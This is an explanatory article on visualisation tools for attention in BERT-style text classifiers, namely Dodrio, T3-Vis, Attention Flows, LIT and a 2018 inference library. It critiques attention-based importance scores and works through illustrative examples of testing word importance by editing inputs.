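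The link also explains very little about the predicted sentiment. If the reviewer had written "stale" instead of "fresh", the sentence would have been less favourable, but "it" would still have meant the film, and the head would probably have linked the two words just as strongly. A link that would probably appear in both versions can't explain why the classifier chose one class over the other. The classifier may not need the pronoun at all, since "fresh" suggests praise whether it applies to the film or the genre. Wang and colleagues don't discuss the predicted label in this example or test whether the prediction changes without the link.

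The node shading is more useful here than the arrows because it shows saliency. A dark "fresh" and a pale "it" would suggest that the pronoun hardly mattered. Dodrio also lists each sentence's true and predicted labels in a table, so users can find misclassified reviews.

### A head that attends only to the separator

Dodrio's importance score, the average of a head's maximum attention weights, comes from *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Voita, Talbot and colleagues, 2019), which called it "confidence" and computed it for translation models. The paper compared confidence with relevance scores, which trace a prediction back through the network to estimate each head's contribution. The two agreed reasonably well, with one clear exception. The most relevant head in the first layer, which attended to the rarest words in the sentence, had low confidence.

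Voita and colleagues left the end-of-sentence symbol out of the calculation because it isn't a real word. Wang and colleagues don't mention leaving out any tokens. This could matter a great deal in BERT, where Clark and colleagues found that separators received over half of all attention in layers 6 to 10, although an even split would have given each separator less than 1%.

The table shows the scores that four invented heads would get on the ten-token film review. The example assumes a sentiment score of 1 for "bor", "##ing" and "short" and 0 for the other seven tokens. Every token in a head follows the same attention pattern, except that the first token attends to itself because it has no previous token.

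| Where each token's attention goes | Semantic score | Average maximum weight | The same, ignoring the separator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 to each of the three sentiment tokens, the rest evenly | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.91 to the previous token, the rest evenly | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 0.91 to the separator, the rest evenly | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| 0.10 to every token | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

By average maximum weight, the separator head is three times as important as the head that gives 90% of its attention to the sentiment words. Leaving out the separator, as Voita and colleagues did, drops the separator head's score from 0.91 to 0.01. The semantic score handles the separator head correctly, but it gives 0.55 to the head that ignores the text, because cosine similarity does not subtract the average first. Colour and size together offer some protection, because the separator head would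 get a large, pale circle, which users can treat as a reason for suspicion.

In Dodrio's example with DistilBERT, a smaller model trained to imitate BERT, Wang and colleagues found that all the heads had importance scores close to 1, and that the circles in the later layers were much paler than in BERT. They suggest that DistilBERT may have learned some other kind of linguistic knowledge. A simpler possibility is that many of those heads attend mostly to a separator, which would also produce large, pale circles. Looking at the attention patterns would probably show whether they do.

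There is good evidence that attention to a separator often has little effect. Clark and colleagues measured how much small changes to each attention weight would affect BERT's error on its pretraining task. From layer 5 onwards, changing the attention to the separator had very little effect. Dodrio offers a similar gradient-based score as an alternative to its default, and anyone using the tool on BERT would benefit from switching to it.

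Recent work on large language models gives more reason to doubt that heads with concentrated attention are important. These models tend to attend heavily to the first token instead of a separator. In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) removed heads one at a time from three models. Removing the heads that attended most to the start token hardly affected accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. When they used this measure to choose which heads to remove from Gemma-3-4B, at a pruning ratio of 12.5%, its average accuracy on eight tests fell only from 0.648 to 0.641.

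In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) treat attention concentrated on a few tokens as a possible sign that a head is inactive, which is nearly the opposite of Dodrio's default. They compared 12 methods of finding inactive heads in 14 models by switching off the heads each method picked. Measuring the size of a head's output relative to the other heads in its layer worked best for eight models and was among the top three methods for 13. Scores based only on attention weights missed inactive heads that this method found.

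However, a user can't dismiss every such head. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) reports that removing heads with similarly high attention on such tokens improved performance in some cases and reduced it in others. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) describes how a head can be useful for some tokens and do nothing for others, so an average over a dataset doesn't show what the head did for one review. These results don't come from BERT-style classifiers, but they make ranking heads by maximum weight alone hard to defend.

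### Importance for the task, and T3-Vis

A more direct way to measure importance is to ask how much worse the classifier would do without the head. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed heads one at a time from a BERT-base fine-tuned to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Most heads made little difference. To remove many heads together without trying every combination, they ranked them by an estimate:

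$$I_h=\mathbb{E}_x\left|\text{Att}_h(x)^T\,\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \text{Att}_h(x)}\right|$$

Here $\text{Att}_h(x)$ is the output of head $h$ on text $x$, $L(x)$ is the classifier's loss, or error, on that text, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ is an average over texts. The formula multiplies the head's output by how fast the loss changes with that output. If a head attends almost entirely to a separator with a very short value vector, its output and score are both close to zero, even though its attention is highly concentrated.

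Removing the lowest-scoring 40% of heads had no noticeable effect on accuracy, but removing more caused a sharp drop. Several heads can do the same job, so a head that seems dispensable alone may matter once others are gone. This makes it harder for a tool to help people find the relevant head, since a prediction may not depend on any single one.

*T3-Vis* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) uses a related estimate. It adds up the gradients of the error on validation data over all of a head's parameters and shows the results as a shaded grid of heads. The user can switch between the average for the dataset and the score for one text, which helps if a head is active only on some texts. T3-Vis starts from the whole dataset, whereas BertViz starts from a text the user already has in mind. Each text is a point on a scatterplot, and the user can filter the points by true and predicted class, select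 one, and examine the heads and saliency scores for that text.

Li and colleagues describe how researchers in their group used this to study the errors of a BERT-based classifier that sorted questions into ten topics. Misclassified texts far from the correctly classified ones were often mislabelled in the dataset, so the researchers concentrated on errors inside a cluster of correct predictions. One was a question about available jobs in Michigan, which belonged under business but which the classifier put under sport. The words that stood out were the job titles "hockey player", "football player" and "baseball player". Li and colleagues write that the model "attended to" these words, but the researchers found them with gradient-based saliency for each class, because attention weights alone could not have shown that the words favoured sport.

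### Evidence from users

Of the three tools, only T3-Vis came with feedback from people outside the development team. Li and colleagues interviewed five language-processing researchers about what such a tool should show, and later presented a design to a focus group of 20. Participants liked its display of attention, especially for longer documents, where BertViz-style lines between tokens become hard to follow. Several worried about how much information the scatterplot loses by reducing the model's vectors to two dimensions. The group watched and discussed a demonstration but didn't use the tool on set tasks, so their comments don't show whether it helps people find important heads or understand a prediction.

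Vig illustrates BertViz with three use cases and reports no user test. Wang and colleagues also rely on their own case studies for Dodrio, and note that researchers had done little to evaluate such tools. In 2021 they were still planning a user study.

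## Attention Flows: tracing attention back from the classification token

BertViz shows which tokens the classification token attends to in the last layer. To find out what those positions drew on, the user has to look up each one in layer 11, then repeat the search in layer 10, and so on. Attention Flows, which DeRose and colleagues presented at IEEE VIS in October 2020, does this search automatically and draws the result as a set of rings. It can also overlay two models to compare BERT before fine-tuning with the classifier made from it. It is separate from the similarly named Attention Flow, which, according to the review *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), uses a maximum-flow algorithm to find the strongest pathways through a transformer.

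### The selection rule

Let $A_j^l(a,b)$ be the weight that token $a$ gives to token $b$ in head $j$ of layer $l$. Attention Flows links the two tokens if

$$A_j^l(a,b) > \tau$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold that the user can change. The search starts in layer 12 with the classification token as the only $a$. Every token it links to becomes a starting point in layer 11, and the search continues in this way down to the first layer. By default, one head above the threshold is enough for a link, but the user can restrict the search to certain heads. DeRose and colleagues don't say what value of $\tau$ they used for any of their pictures.

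Suppose the input is the film review "The plot was boring but short.", each layer has only two heads, and the threshold is 0.2. In head 1 of layer 12, the classification token gives 0.50 of its attention to "bor" and 0.30 to the separator. In head 2, it gives 0.35 to "short" and 0.25 to "bor". Its other weights are all 0.05 or less, so the search selects "bor", "short" and the separator.

In layer 11, the search uses only the rows of those three tokens. In head 1, "bor" gives 0.60 to "plot", "short" gives 0.40 to "but" and 0.19 to "plot", and the separator gives 0.90 to itself. In head 2, all three give 0.70 to the separator. If no other weight exceeds 0.2, the search now selects "plot", "but" and the separator. It drops the link from "short" to "plot" because the weight is 0.01 below the threshold.

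Attention Flows also summarises the graph above the text, where each token gets up to five circles. The number of circles comes from an influence score:

$$I_l(w)=\frac{1}{L-l+1}\sum_{l'=l}^{L}0.5^{\,L-l'}\,c_{l'}(w)$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers, $l$ is the layer the user has selected, and $c_{l'}(w)$ is the number of links to token $w$ in layer $l'$, with each head counted separately. A link counts half as much for every layer further from the output. The tool rounds the score up to a whole number and stops at five. For the example, this gives:

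| Token | Links in layer 12 | Links in layer 11 | Circles, layer 12 selected | Score, layer 11 selected | Circles, layer 11 selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "bor" | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.00 | 1 |
| "short" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Separator | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1.50 | 2 |
| "plot" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| "but" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |

With layer 12 selected, "bor" has the most circles, but one layer further back the separator has more. The score counts links, not their weights, so it favours tokens that receive attention from many others. DeRose and colleagues set the limit of five circles because tokens such as punctuation can have very many links.

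### Rings and colours

The main view has the classification token at its centre. The ring around it holds the tokens selected in layer 12, the next ring those selected in layer 11, and so on outwards. According to DeRose and colleagues, the number of tokens grows by at most 5 to 10 from one ring to the next, and the larger outer rings give the longer lists more room. A smaller diagram beside the main view shows where the selected tokens appear in the original text.

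Each token has 12 small marks beside it, one for each head. A mark's colour shows how many tokens in the layer below that head links the token to. A line chart under the token shows the positions of the tokens that attend to it. A peak left of centre means they come earlier in the text, and a peak in the centre means the token attends to itself. Clicking on a token highlights every path into and out of it. Selecting two tokens in different rings highlights the tokens and heads on the paths between them.

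Attention Flows compares two models by drawing both graphs in the same rings. Turquoise marks what appears only in the pretrained model, purple marks what appears only in the fine-tuned one, and orange marks what appears in both. The circles above the text use the same colors, so a token with two circles in the pretrained model and four in the fine-tuned one gets two orange and two purple circles.

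These colours depend heavily on the threshold. With $\tau$ at 0.2, a weight that rises from 0.19 to 0.21 during fine-tuning appears as a new link, while one that rises from 0.25 to 0.90 appears as a link that both models share. Moving the threshold up and down is a quick way to check whether a difference is real.

Users can browse texts by predicted class, but DeRose and colleagues describe no display of class probabilities. As with BertViz, users therefore can't tell a near tie from a confident prediction.

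### Why attention and not gradients

Attention Flows uses attention to compare the pretrained and fine-tuned models because both have attention weights. Gradient-based saliency scores start from a class score, which depends on *W*, the matrix of class weights. Before fine-tuning, *W* has not learned anything about the task, so DeRose and colleagues consider gradients "not particularly meaningful" for the pretrained model.

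This is a good reason not to compare the two models by gradients, but the fine-tuned model has a trained *W*, so the tool could have shown that model's saliency scores beside the rings. The pretrained model's classification token has not learned the task either, so the turquoise paths in its graph don't lead to any decision about the task.

DeRose and colleagues also point out that the classification token's final vector is likely to matter for the prediction, because fine-tuning adds only a simple step after it. That justifies starting the search from this token, but it doesn't establish that the words with the largest attention weights matter most to its vector.

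Other work suggests that the classification token is a good place to look for the effects of fine-tuning. *Pretrained Transformers for Simple Question Answering over Knowledge Graphs* (2020) compared BERT's average attention on example questions before and after fine-tuning. The overall pattern stayed roughly the same, but the classification token's attention, which had focused mainly on punctuation, changed considerably.

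### Questions, paraphrases and entailment

DeRose and colleagues tried the tool on three GLUE tasks, each of which sorts pairs of sentences into two classes. Their fine-tuned BERT-base reached 91% accuracy at deciding whether a sentence answers a question, 86.5% at recognising paraphrases, and 68.6% at deciding whether the first sentence implies the second (entailment).

One question asks what percentage of some farmland grows wheat, and the sentence paired with it says that more than 50% of the area does. Selecting "more than 50%" in the fine-tuned model leads back to "what" one layer earlier, and then to the rest of the question. In another pair, the fine-tuned model's "1950s" in the answer depends on "what year" in the question, while the pretrained model mostly doesn't attend to the answer. The training labels indicate only whether the sentence answers the question, not which words are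 the answer. DeRose and colleagues therefore take these links as a sign that the classifier has learned something relevant to the task.

For paraphrase detection, Attention Flows examines sentence pairs with different meanings. In a pair about a racehorse, the fine-tuned model links "looking to" in one sentence with "solid chance to" in the other, while the pretrained model's attention stays close to the selected words. The paper concludes that fine-tuning shifts attention from matching phrases to phrases that distinguish the sentences.

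The words "horse racing" fit this conclusion less well. They appear in only one of the two sentences, yet the pretrained model gave them more influence than the fine-tuned model did. DeRose and colleagues explain this by saying that the phrase doesn't distinguish the sentences. That may be true of their meaning, but if a difference in wording counts only when a reader considers it important, almost any pattern of attention could fit the conclusion.

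The entailment examples raise a similar problem. In one, the first sentence says that Hepburn's family will receive the proceeds of a sale, and the second says that the proceeds go to the family. DeRose and colleagues selected "receive" and "go", and the fine-tuned model's path between them passed through "family" and "hepburn". In the other, the first sentence says that Doha is the capital city of Qatar, and the second says that "qatar is located in doha". The fine-tuned model's paths from "qatar" to "doha" included "capital city" and "located in".

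In both cases, the researchers chose the two ends of the path because they already knew which words should matter. Attention Flows gives the correct answer for each pair but not the classifier's prediction. This is a serious omission because the classifier gets almost a third of such pairs wrong. If it had wrongly accepted the claim about Qatar, the path through "located in" would hardly be evidence that it understood the relation.

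Experiments in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) also provide evidence for a cruder strategy. The researchers fine-tuned BERT-base on seven GLUE tasks, including these three, then disabled one head at a time by making it attend equally to every token. On entailment, the classifier relied on one head in layer 2 and one in layer 4, both of which gave high weights to words that appear in both sentences. Kovaleva and colleagues think it was most likely comparing the sentences word by word. Such a classifier could easily get the Qatar example wrong, because both sentences mention Qatar and Doha.

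Those two heads would hardly affect the influence circles. A link in layer 4 counts 1/256 as much as a link in layer 12, and a link in layer 2 counts 1/1,024 as much. The rings include these layers, but far from the centre, where the search has already collected many tokens.

Kovaleva and colleagues found that, on most tasks, fine-tuning changed attention most in the last two layers, which supports giving the later layers more space. But in the last layer of the fine-tuned models, the classification token attended most to the separator on the paraphrase task, and to punctuation on the question and entailment tasks. Some heads attended more to nouns, direct objects or negations after fine-tuning, but the weights on these words were negligible compared with those on the special tokens. An Attention Flows user may therefore have to choose between a high threshold that hides these changes and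 a low one that clutters the rings.

### Ten people try the tool

DeRose and colleagues collected feedback from three academic language-processing researchers and seven people recruited through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. The Prolific recruits said they had an undergraduate education in computer science. Everyone received a short explanation and sentences from the three tasks, used the tool freely, and then answered a survey about what they had found and how easy the tool was to use.

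One of the researchers understood the display "without having to read the instructions". Another liked the circles above the text but found the rings rather complex, and the third said the colours helped show patterns quickly. All seven Prolific participants thought the fine-tuned model attended better to relevant details, mentioning numbers, verbs and objects among other things. Two said the tool took a while to understand, and others didn't see the purpose of some of its interactions.

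The survey gives some idea of usability, but the seven participants' agreement doesn't mean that they understood the models. They had no task with a right answer, such as predicting the classifier's output for a new pair. They may also have expected the fine-tuned model to look better because they knew which one it was. Hiding the models' names would have been an easy way to test this.

Attention Flows also shows only one example at a time, and DeRose and colleagues acknowledge that users need a way to summarise many of them. Some recent comparisons cover a whole dataset instead. *DeformAr* (2025), a tool for models that find names in text, has a grid showing how similar each head's attention is before and after fine-tuning, averaged over a test set. *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-like Models on Summarization Tasks* (2025) presents a similar grid for GPT-2, in which two heads changed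 noticeably more than the rest. Such a grid could help an Attention Flows user choose which heads to follow, though it doesn't show which words they link.

### What the graph omits

Attention Flows correctly uses only the classification token's row in layer 12, since no other row in that layer affects the prediction. In lower layers, it follows the rows of positions that feed into that token. Its weaknesses come from its criteria for keeping links in the graph.

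Each row of attention weights adds up to 1, so at a threshold of 0.2 a head can give any token at most four links, and a head that spreads its attention evenly over five or more tokens gives it none. By Clark and colleagues' measurements, the classification token's last-layer attention in pretrained BERT is about as diffuse as an even split of roughly 0.02 per token. A head with attention this diffuse would disappear from the graph at any threshold much above 0.02, although its small weights might together matter a great deal. Heads are more likely to disappear this way in longer texts.

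A link also doesn't show the length or direction of the value vector that the weight multiplies. In the worked example, the separator has five links and "plot" has one, but the separator may contribute less if its value vectors are short, as Kobayashi and colleagues often found.

The graph also leaves out the residual connection, which may carry most of the information. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) estimated how much of a position's new vector comes from other positions in each attention step. Methods based only on attention gave a share of 84–97%, but including the residual connection and the rescaling after it reduced the share to about 16–19% on average. In the worked example, "bor" drops out of the second ring because it gives itself little attention in layer 11, yet most of the vector at that position probably came straight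 from the same position one layer below.

The rings label each position with its original word, even in deep layers where its vector has mixed with information from other words. DeRose and colleagues reply that, at least for paraphrases, BERT seems to retain tokens' identities in deep layers, because those layers attend to the words that distinguish the sentences. This argument is circular, because the tool supplies the labels. A link to the position of "preposterous" in layer 11 doesn't show that the vector there still represents that word. The low mixing shares give the reply some independent support, but they cover only one layer at a time. DeRose and colleagues also assume the opposite when they write that a token connected by a single long path has little influence because its identity is probably lost on the way.

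### Tracing contributions instead of weights

Later work kept the backward search and changed what the threshold applies to. Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, treat each new vector $y$ in a language model as a sum of incoming vectors $z_1, z_2, \dots$ In an attention step, these are the value vectors after each head has transformed and weighted them, plus the old vector from the residual connection. The importance of each one depends on how close it is to the sum:

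$$\text{importance}(z_j,y)=\frac{p_j}{\sum_k p_k},\qquad p_j=\max\left(\lVert y\rVert_1-\lVert z_j-y\rVert_1,\,0\right)$$

The double bars mean the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. For example, (3, 0) and (0, 1) add up to (3, 1), so their values of $p$ are 3 and 1, and their importance is 0.75 and 0.25. A separator with an attention weight of 0.9 but a value vector close to zero has an importance close to zero, so the search drops it.

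Ferrando and Voita compared their results on GPT-2 with those of patching, which replaces some of a model's internal values with those from a contrasting text and measures how the prediction changes. On a task that requires the model to work out who received an object, their graphs contained mostly heads that patching had already identified, along with some that seem useful for almost any text. Their method took 5 seconds for 50 examples, while an automated form of patching took 8 minutes. The *LM Transparency Tool* (2024) makes these graphs interactive.

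Ferrando and Voita worked with language models that predict the next token, so their results don't show how well the method would work on a BERT classifier. In such a classifier, the method would trace contributions to the classification token's vector, so its graph would be the same for every class, as the attention weights are.

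## Editing the input or the attention and watching the probabilities

A user who sees "boring" shaded in a review can test its importance by changing the word and running the classifier again. AttViz makes this slow because it displays stored results, and BertViz redraws the attention but doesn't show the prediction. *Visual Interrogation of Attention-Based Models for Natural Language Inference and Machine Comprehension* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2018) presents a Python library that shows the edit and the new prediction on one screen. The library also lets the user change the attention weights directly, which AttViz, BertViz, Dodrio and Attention Flows don't allow. Google's Language Interpretability Tool (LIT), released two years later, lets the user edit only the input, but it works with transformers and can display attention, saliency scores and class probabilities together.

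### Three probabilities as one point

The main example in Liu and colleagues' paper is natural language inference, a three-class version of the entailment task: the first sentence (the premise) can imply the second (the hypothesis), contradict it, or leave it open (neutral). Because the three probabilities add up to 1, the library can draw them as a single point in a triangle with one class at each corner:

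$$x=p_E v_E+p_C v_C+p_N v_N$$

Here $v_E$, $v_C$ and $v_N$ are the positions of the corners for entailment, contradiction and neutral, and $p_E$, $p_C$ and $p_N$ are the probabilities of those classes. A probability of 1 puts the point on that class's corner, and three equal probabilities put it in the centre. The decision boundaries, where two classes tie for the highest probability, run from the centre to the middle of each side.

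The same display would work for three sentiment classes. The film review "The plot was boring but short." had probabilities of 0.71 for "negative", 0.26 for "neutral" and 0.04 for "positive". Its point would lie close to the side between "negative" and "neutral", a little over a quarter of the way from the "negative" corner to the "neutral" corner.

In the triangle, a large yellow circle marks the original prediction, small grey circles mark the predictions for edited versions, and contour lines show where the circles cluster. Unlike AttViz's bar, which shows one prediction across any number of classes, the triangle can show many predictions at once, but only for three classes. If the grey circles stay close to the yellow one, the wording hardly affects the prediction. If they spread across a boundary, the label depends on small changes in wording, and the user should be slow to attribute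 a new label to any one word.

Users can edit the sentence by hand or have the library produce variants. It can replace nouns and verbs with synonyms from WordNet, a database of word meanings, or translate the sentence into several other languages and back into English.

### The green jacket and the green tea

Liu and colleagues demonstrate attention editing on the decomposable attention model, a 2016 design that predates the transformer. For each word in one sentence, the model takes a weighted average of the words in the other sentence and compares the word with that average. It adds up these comparisons to score the three classes. The weights therefore align the words of the two sentences, and they all fit in one grid.

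In one example, the premise is "A woman in a green jacket is drinking tea" and the hypothesis is "A woman is drinking green tea". The right answer is neutral, since the tea could be green or black, but the model predicted entailment. Its attention aligned the "green" of the jacket with the "green" of the tea, so every important word in the hypothesis matched an identical word in the premise, which would explain the mistake. The library also draws the grammatical structure of each sentence, which the model has no access to. The drawing shows that the first "green" describes the jacket and the second describes the tea.

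When the user opens a small window and removes the alignment between the two "greens", the prediction changes to neutral. This is better evidence than a picture of the weights because it shows that the model's answer for this pair of sentences depended on that alignment.

The result doesn't show that the model's mistake was this particular alignment. If the user had removed the correct alignment between "woman" and "woman", the hypothesis would again have contained a word without a partner, and the prediction might also have changed to neutral. Liu and colleagues report no such comparison. They also knew the right answer when they chose which weight to remove, and they don't report how many wrong predictions a user can correct this way. The edit changes one output but not the model, so the next sentence with two "greens" could cause the same error.

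The paper also doesn't specify what the edit did to the other weights. Suppose the attention weights from "green" in the hypothesis were 0.70 for "green" in the premise, 0.15 for "jacket", 0.10 for "tea" and 0.05 for the rest. If the library sets the 0.70 to zero and leaves the others alone, the weights add up to only 0.30, and the model receives a much weaker average than usual. If the library rescales the remaining weights to add up to 1, "jacket" rises to 0.50 and "tea" to 0.33. Either side effect could have contributed to the new prediction.

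Editing the text would be a useful second test. Changing the jacket from green to red removes the matching word without adjusting any weight by hand, while the sentence stays natural and the right answer stays neutral. If the match caused the error, the probability of entailment should fall. The probability might shift to contradiction instead of neutral, because the model could align "red" with "green" and treat them as conflicting colours, which would also be informative.

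Attention editing is harder to interpret in BERT. A user trying to cut the link between two words would have to choose among 144 attention matrices, and the information could still travel through another head or through a third word in a lower layer. Michel and colleagues found that most heads could be removed one at a time with little effect, so editing a single weight would often change little. A later section covers published experiments that alter or remove attention weights across many texts, which avoids relying on one well-chosen example.

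Liu and colleagues also asked five doctoral-level students with a language-processing background to use the library for 30 minutes and comment on it. Most thought it let them refine their questions step by step and find possible problems with the model. Some said it might not give enough guidance to people without an in-depth understanding of the model. These are the opinions of five specialists, who had no set task and no other tool for comparison. The comment about guidance seems more useful, because being able to choose any edit only helps users who know which edits would be informative.

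### Attention, saliency and an editor in LIT

*The Language Interpretability Tool* (Tenney, Wexler and colleagues, 2020) describes LIT as a set of panels that respond to one another. The upper half of the screen holds a table of texts, a map of the dataset and an editor for the selected text. Tabs in the lower half hold the other panels, including class probabilities, saliency maps and attention for each layer and head. One screenshot shows a BERT sentiment classifier's predictions beside its attention, with the editor above them.

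LIT runs the classifier on a server, so an edited text gets a new prediction straight away. The editor saves each edit as a new text and leaves the original unchanged. The *UI Guide* from PAIR, the Google team behind LIT, describes how to pin the original and compare it with the edited text in every panel that supports comparison. Users can also load stored predictions instead of a live model, but then, as in AttViz, they can't test new texts.

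According to PAIR's *Components and Features*, the user can choose which class the saliency maps explain. The gradient-dot-input method multiplies each token's vector by the gradient of the class score. A negative result suggests that the score would rise without the token, which the user can test by deleting it in the editor. Another method, gradient norm, measures only the size of the gradient, so it doesn't show whether a token raises or lowers the score.

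### The gangster film

Tenney and colleagues demonstrate the tool by testing how well a BERT classifier handles negation. They searched the development set of SST, the film-review dataset that Dodrio also uses, and found 56 sentences containing "not". The classifier got all 56 right, but one that gets about 5% of such sentences wrong would still have a one in twenty chance of doing the same. Many of the sentences may also contain other words that indicate the correct label.

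They then examined one negative review, "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie." In the saliency maps, "not" and "ultimate" appeared important. Deleting "not" changed the prediction to strongly positive. Replacing "ultimate" with "worst" in the original sentence, which gives "not the worst", produced a mildly positive score.

| | "ultimate" | "worst" |
|---|---|---|
| With "not" | Negative | Mildly positive |
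| Without "not" | Strongly positive | Not reported |

The first edit shows that the prediction depends on "not", but a crude classifier that treats "not" as a negative word wherever it appears would behave the same way. In the second edit, replacing "ultimate" with "worst" after "not" raised the positive score. If each word added a fixed amount to that score, "worst" would have to be a more positive word than "ultimate", which is very unlikely. The classifier probably combines "not" with the word it modifies, at least in this sentence. Testing "It's the worst depression-era gangster movie" would complete the table and check this directly.

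This result also shows a limit of shading each word by its own importance. "Not" lowers the positive score next to "ultimate" and presumably raises it next to "worst", so no single importance value for "not" would fit both cases.

None of this evidence comes from LIT's attention panel. Tenney and colleagues chose the words from saliency maps and tested them with edits, and they don't report how much attention "not" received. The paper's other two case studies, on gender bias and text summaries, don't use attention either. LIT can display attention alongside a test of a word's importance, but these examples don't show that attention would have identified the right words.

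### Whether LIT still displays attention

PAIR renamed LIT the Learning Interpretability Tool in version 0.5 because the tool had begun to support images and tables as well as text. Descriptions of it have since become less clear about attention. An older package description, PyPI's *Language Interpretability Tool (LIT)*, lists attention as a way to explain predictions. The equivalent list in the code repository, PAIR's *Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT)*, includes saliency maps but not attention. The user guide has no section on attention, although it warns that its list of panels may be incomplete.

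Other documents suggest that the panel still exists. PAIR's description of LIT's components includes the code a model needs to supply attention weights, and PAIR's *A Quick Tour of the Learning Interpretability Tool* directs users to the "Explanations" tab for saliency maps and attention. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.lit package*, TransformerLens, a separate library for studying the internals of language models, includes a wrapper that passes attention patterns to LIT for display.

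PAIR's *Releases*, which covers versions 0.4 to 1.1.1, doesn't mention removing the attention panel. Neither do the version 1.3 notes reproduced by SourceForge (2024), which mainly concern large language models and cloud deployment. The latest version listed in Google's *lit-nlp 1.3.1* (2024) dates from December 2024.

LIT therefore probably still includes the attention display, but the notes alone don't confirm this. LIT shows a panel only if the model returns the data for it, so a user with a poorly configured model could find the display missing and wrongly conclude that PAIR had removed it. The best check is to install the current version, load a classifier that returns an array of attention weights for each layer, and look under "Explanations".

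### Testing a highlighted word

Suppose a user inspects the classification row of BERT's last layer for the film review, averaged over the heads. The two pieces of "boring" together receive 0.40 of the attention, "short" receives 0.06 and "plot" 0.05. The user should first write down an interpretation that could turn out to be wrong, such as "The classifier would be much less likely to choose 'negative' without the word 'boring'." This is a claim about the output, whereas "The model focuses on 'boring'" only repeats the display.

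Next, the user predicts the size of the change before making the edit. For example, they might expect that replacing "boring" with a milder adjective will lower the probability of "negative" by at least 0.2, and that similar changes to "plot" and "short" will lower it by less than 0.1. The user has to predict the direction from their own knowledge of the word. Writing the numbers down beforehand makes it harder to treat any result as confirmation.

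When the classifier is very confident, a large change in its scores can barely change the probabilities. The review's scores were 2.0 for "negative", 1.0 for "neutral" and −1.0 for "positive". If an edit lowers the first score by 1, the probability of "negative" falls from 0.71 to 0.47. If the first score had been 6.0, the same edit would lower the probability only from 0.99 to 0.98. In Liu and colleagues' triangle, the first change would be obvious and the second almost invisible. Recording the gap between the two highest scores is therefore useful too, because it falls by 1 in both cases. The user can calculate the gap by dividing the highest probability by the second highest and taking the natural logarithm of the result.

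After making the edit, the user should make comparable edits to words that get little attention. The table shows invented results for the film review, where the gap is between "negative" and "neutral".

| Edit | Attention on the original word | Probability of "negative" | Change in score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.71 | |
| "boring" to "simple" | 0.40 | 0.33 | −1.5 |
| "plot" to "story" | 0.05 | 0.73 | +0.1 |
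| "short" to "brief" | 0.06 | 0.68 | −0.1 |
| "short" to "original" | 0.06 | 0.30 | −1.6 |

Replacing "boring" with "simple" changes the meaning of the review, but replacing "short" with "brief" hardly does, so comparing only these two edits would mislead a user into concluding that attention had identified the important word. Replacing "short" with a word that has a different meaning changes the gap slightly more than replacing "boring" did, even though "short" had much less attention. Synonyms are still useful because they show how much the prediction moves when nothing important has changed. Here it moves by about 0.1, so a change of 0.1 after some other edit would mean very little.

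A replacement word can also affect the probabilities itself. "Original" is praise, so part of the fall may come from adding it rather than from removing "short". Averaging the results of several replacements for each word reduces this problem. LIT's word replacer can help, since it accepts more than one substitute for a word and applies them to every selected text that contains it.

One review isn't enough to judge whether attention is a good guide to which words matter to a classifier. The user could repeat the comparison on 20 texts, each time editing one word with high attention and a similar word with low attention. If attention were unrelated to importance, the high-attention edit would change the probabilities more in about half of the texts, and there would be only about a 2% chance of it doing so in 15 or more. The user needs to choose the texts and words by a fixed rule, such as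 taking the adjectives with the most and least attention, because picking promising examples by eye would make the count meaningless.

Even a clear result from editing the text would show only that the classifier depends on the words that receive attention. The classifier recalculates all its attention weights for the edited text, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the original weight. Editing the weight itself, as in the 2018 library, keeps the words the same and tests whether the information travels through that link. If BERT also carries a word's information through other heads, editing the word could easily change the probabilities while editing the weight does not.

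### Edits that mislead

Deleting a word is the simplest edit, but it often leaves unnatural text. Without "boring", the film review becomes "The plot was but short." A classifier trained on ordinary reviews has probably seen few sentences like this, so its probabilities may change because the sentence is strange rather than because "boring" is missing. Deleting "not" from the gangster-film review works much better because it leaves a normal sentence.

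Deleting a word also shifts the tokens after it. Removing the two pieces of "boring" gives "but", "short", the full stop and the separator new position vectors, and so does replacing "boring" with a word that the tokeniser keeps whole. A user can keep the positions fixed by replacing each piece with a mask token, which BERT learned to handle in pretraining. However, fine-tuning may not have included masks, so the masked text could be unusual for the classifier in another way.

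These problems also affect some of LIT's automatic methods. LIME, one of its saliency methods, generally drops or masks tokens many times and fits a linear model to the resulting predictions. If the classifier responds strangely to broken sentences, LIME's scores will partly reflect that. Agreement between a LIME map and a deletion test is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, because both depend on the same kind of edit. PAIR also warns that LIME can be noisy on longer texts, where there are more tokens to remove, and suggests increasing the number of samples.

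A small change in probability after a deletion can also be misleading. In "The plot was boring and dull", either adjective may be enough for a confident "negative", so deleting one might barely change the probability. A user who tested them separately might conclude that neither mattered, but replacing both together would reveal their effect.

Synonyms and paraphrases can make the edited text more natural, but not reliably. Liu and colleagues warn that WordNet often suggests rare words or obscure uses, and that even a reasonable synonym may change the meaning of a sentence. Translating a sentence into another language and back can produce a better paraphrase, but it may change several words at once, so it is hard to tell which of them changed the prediction.

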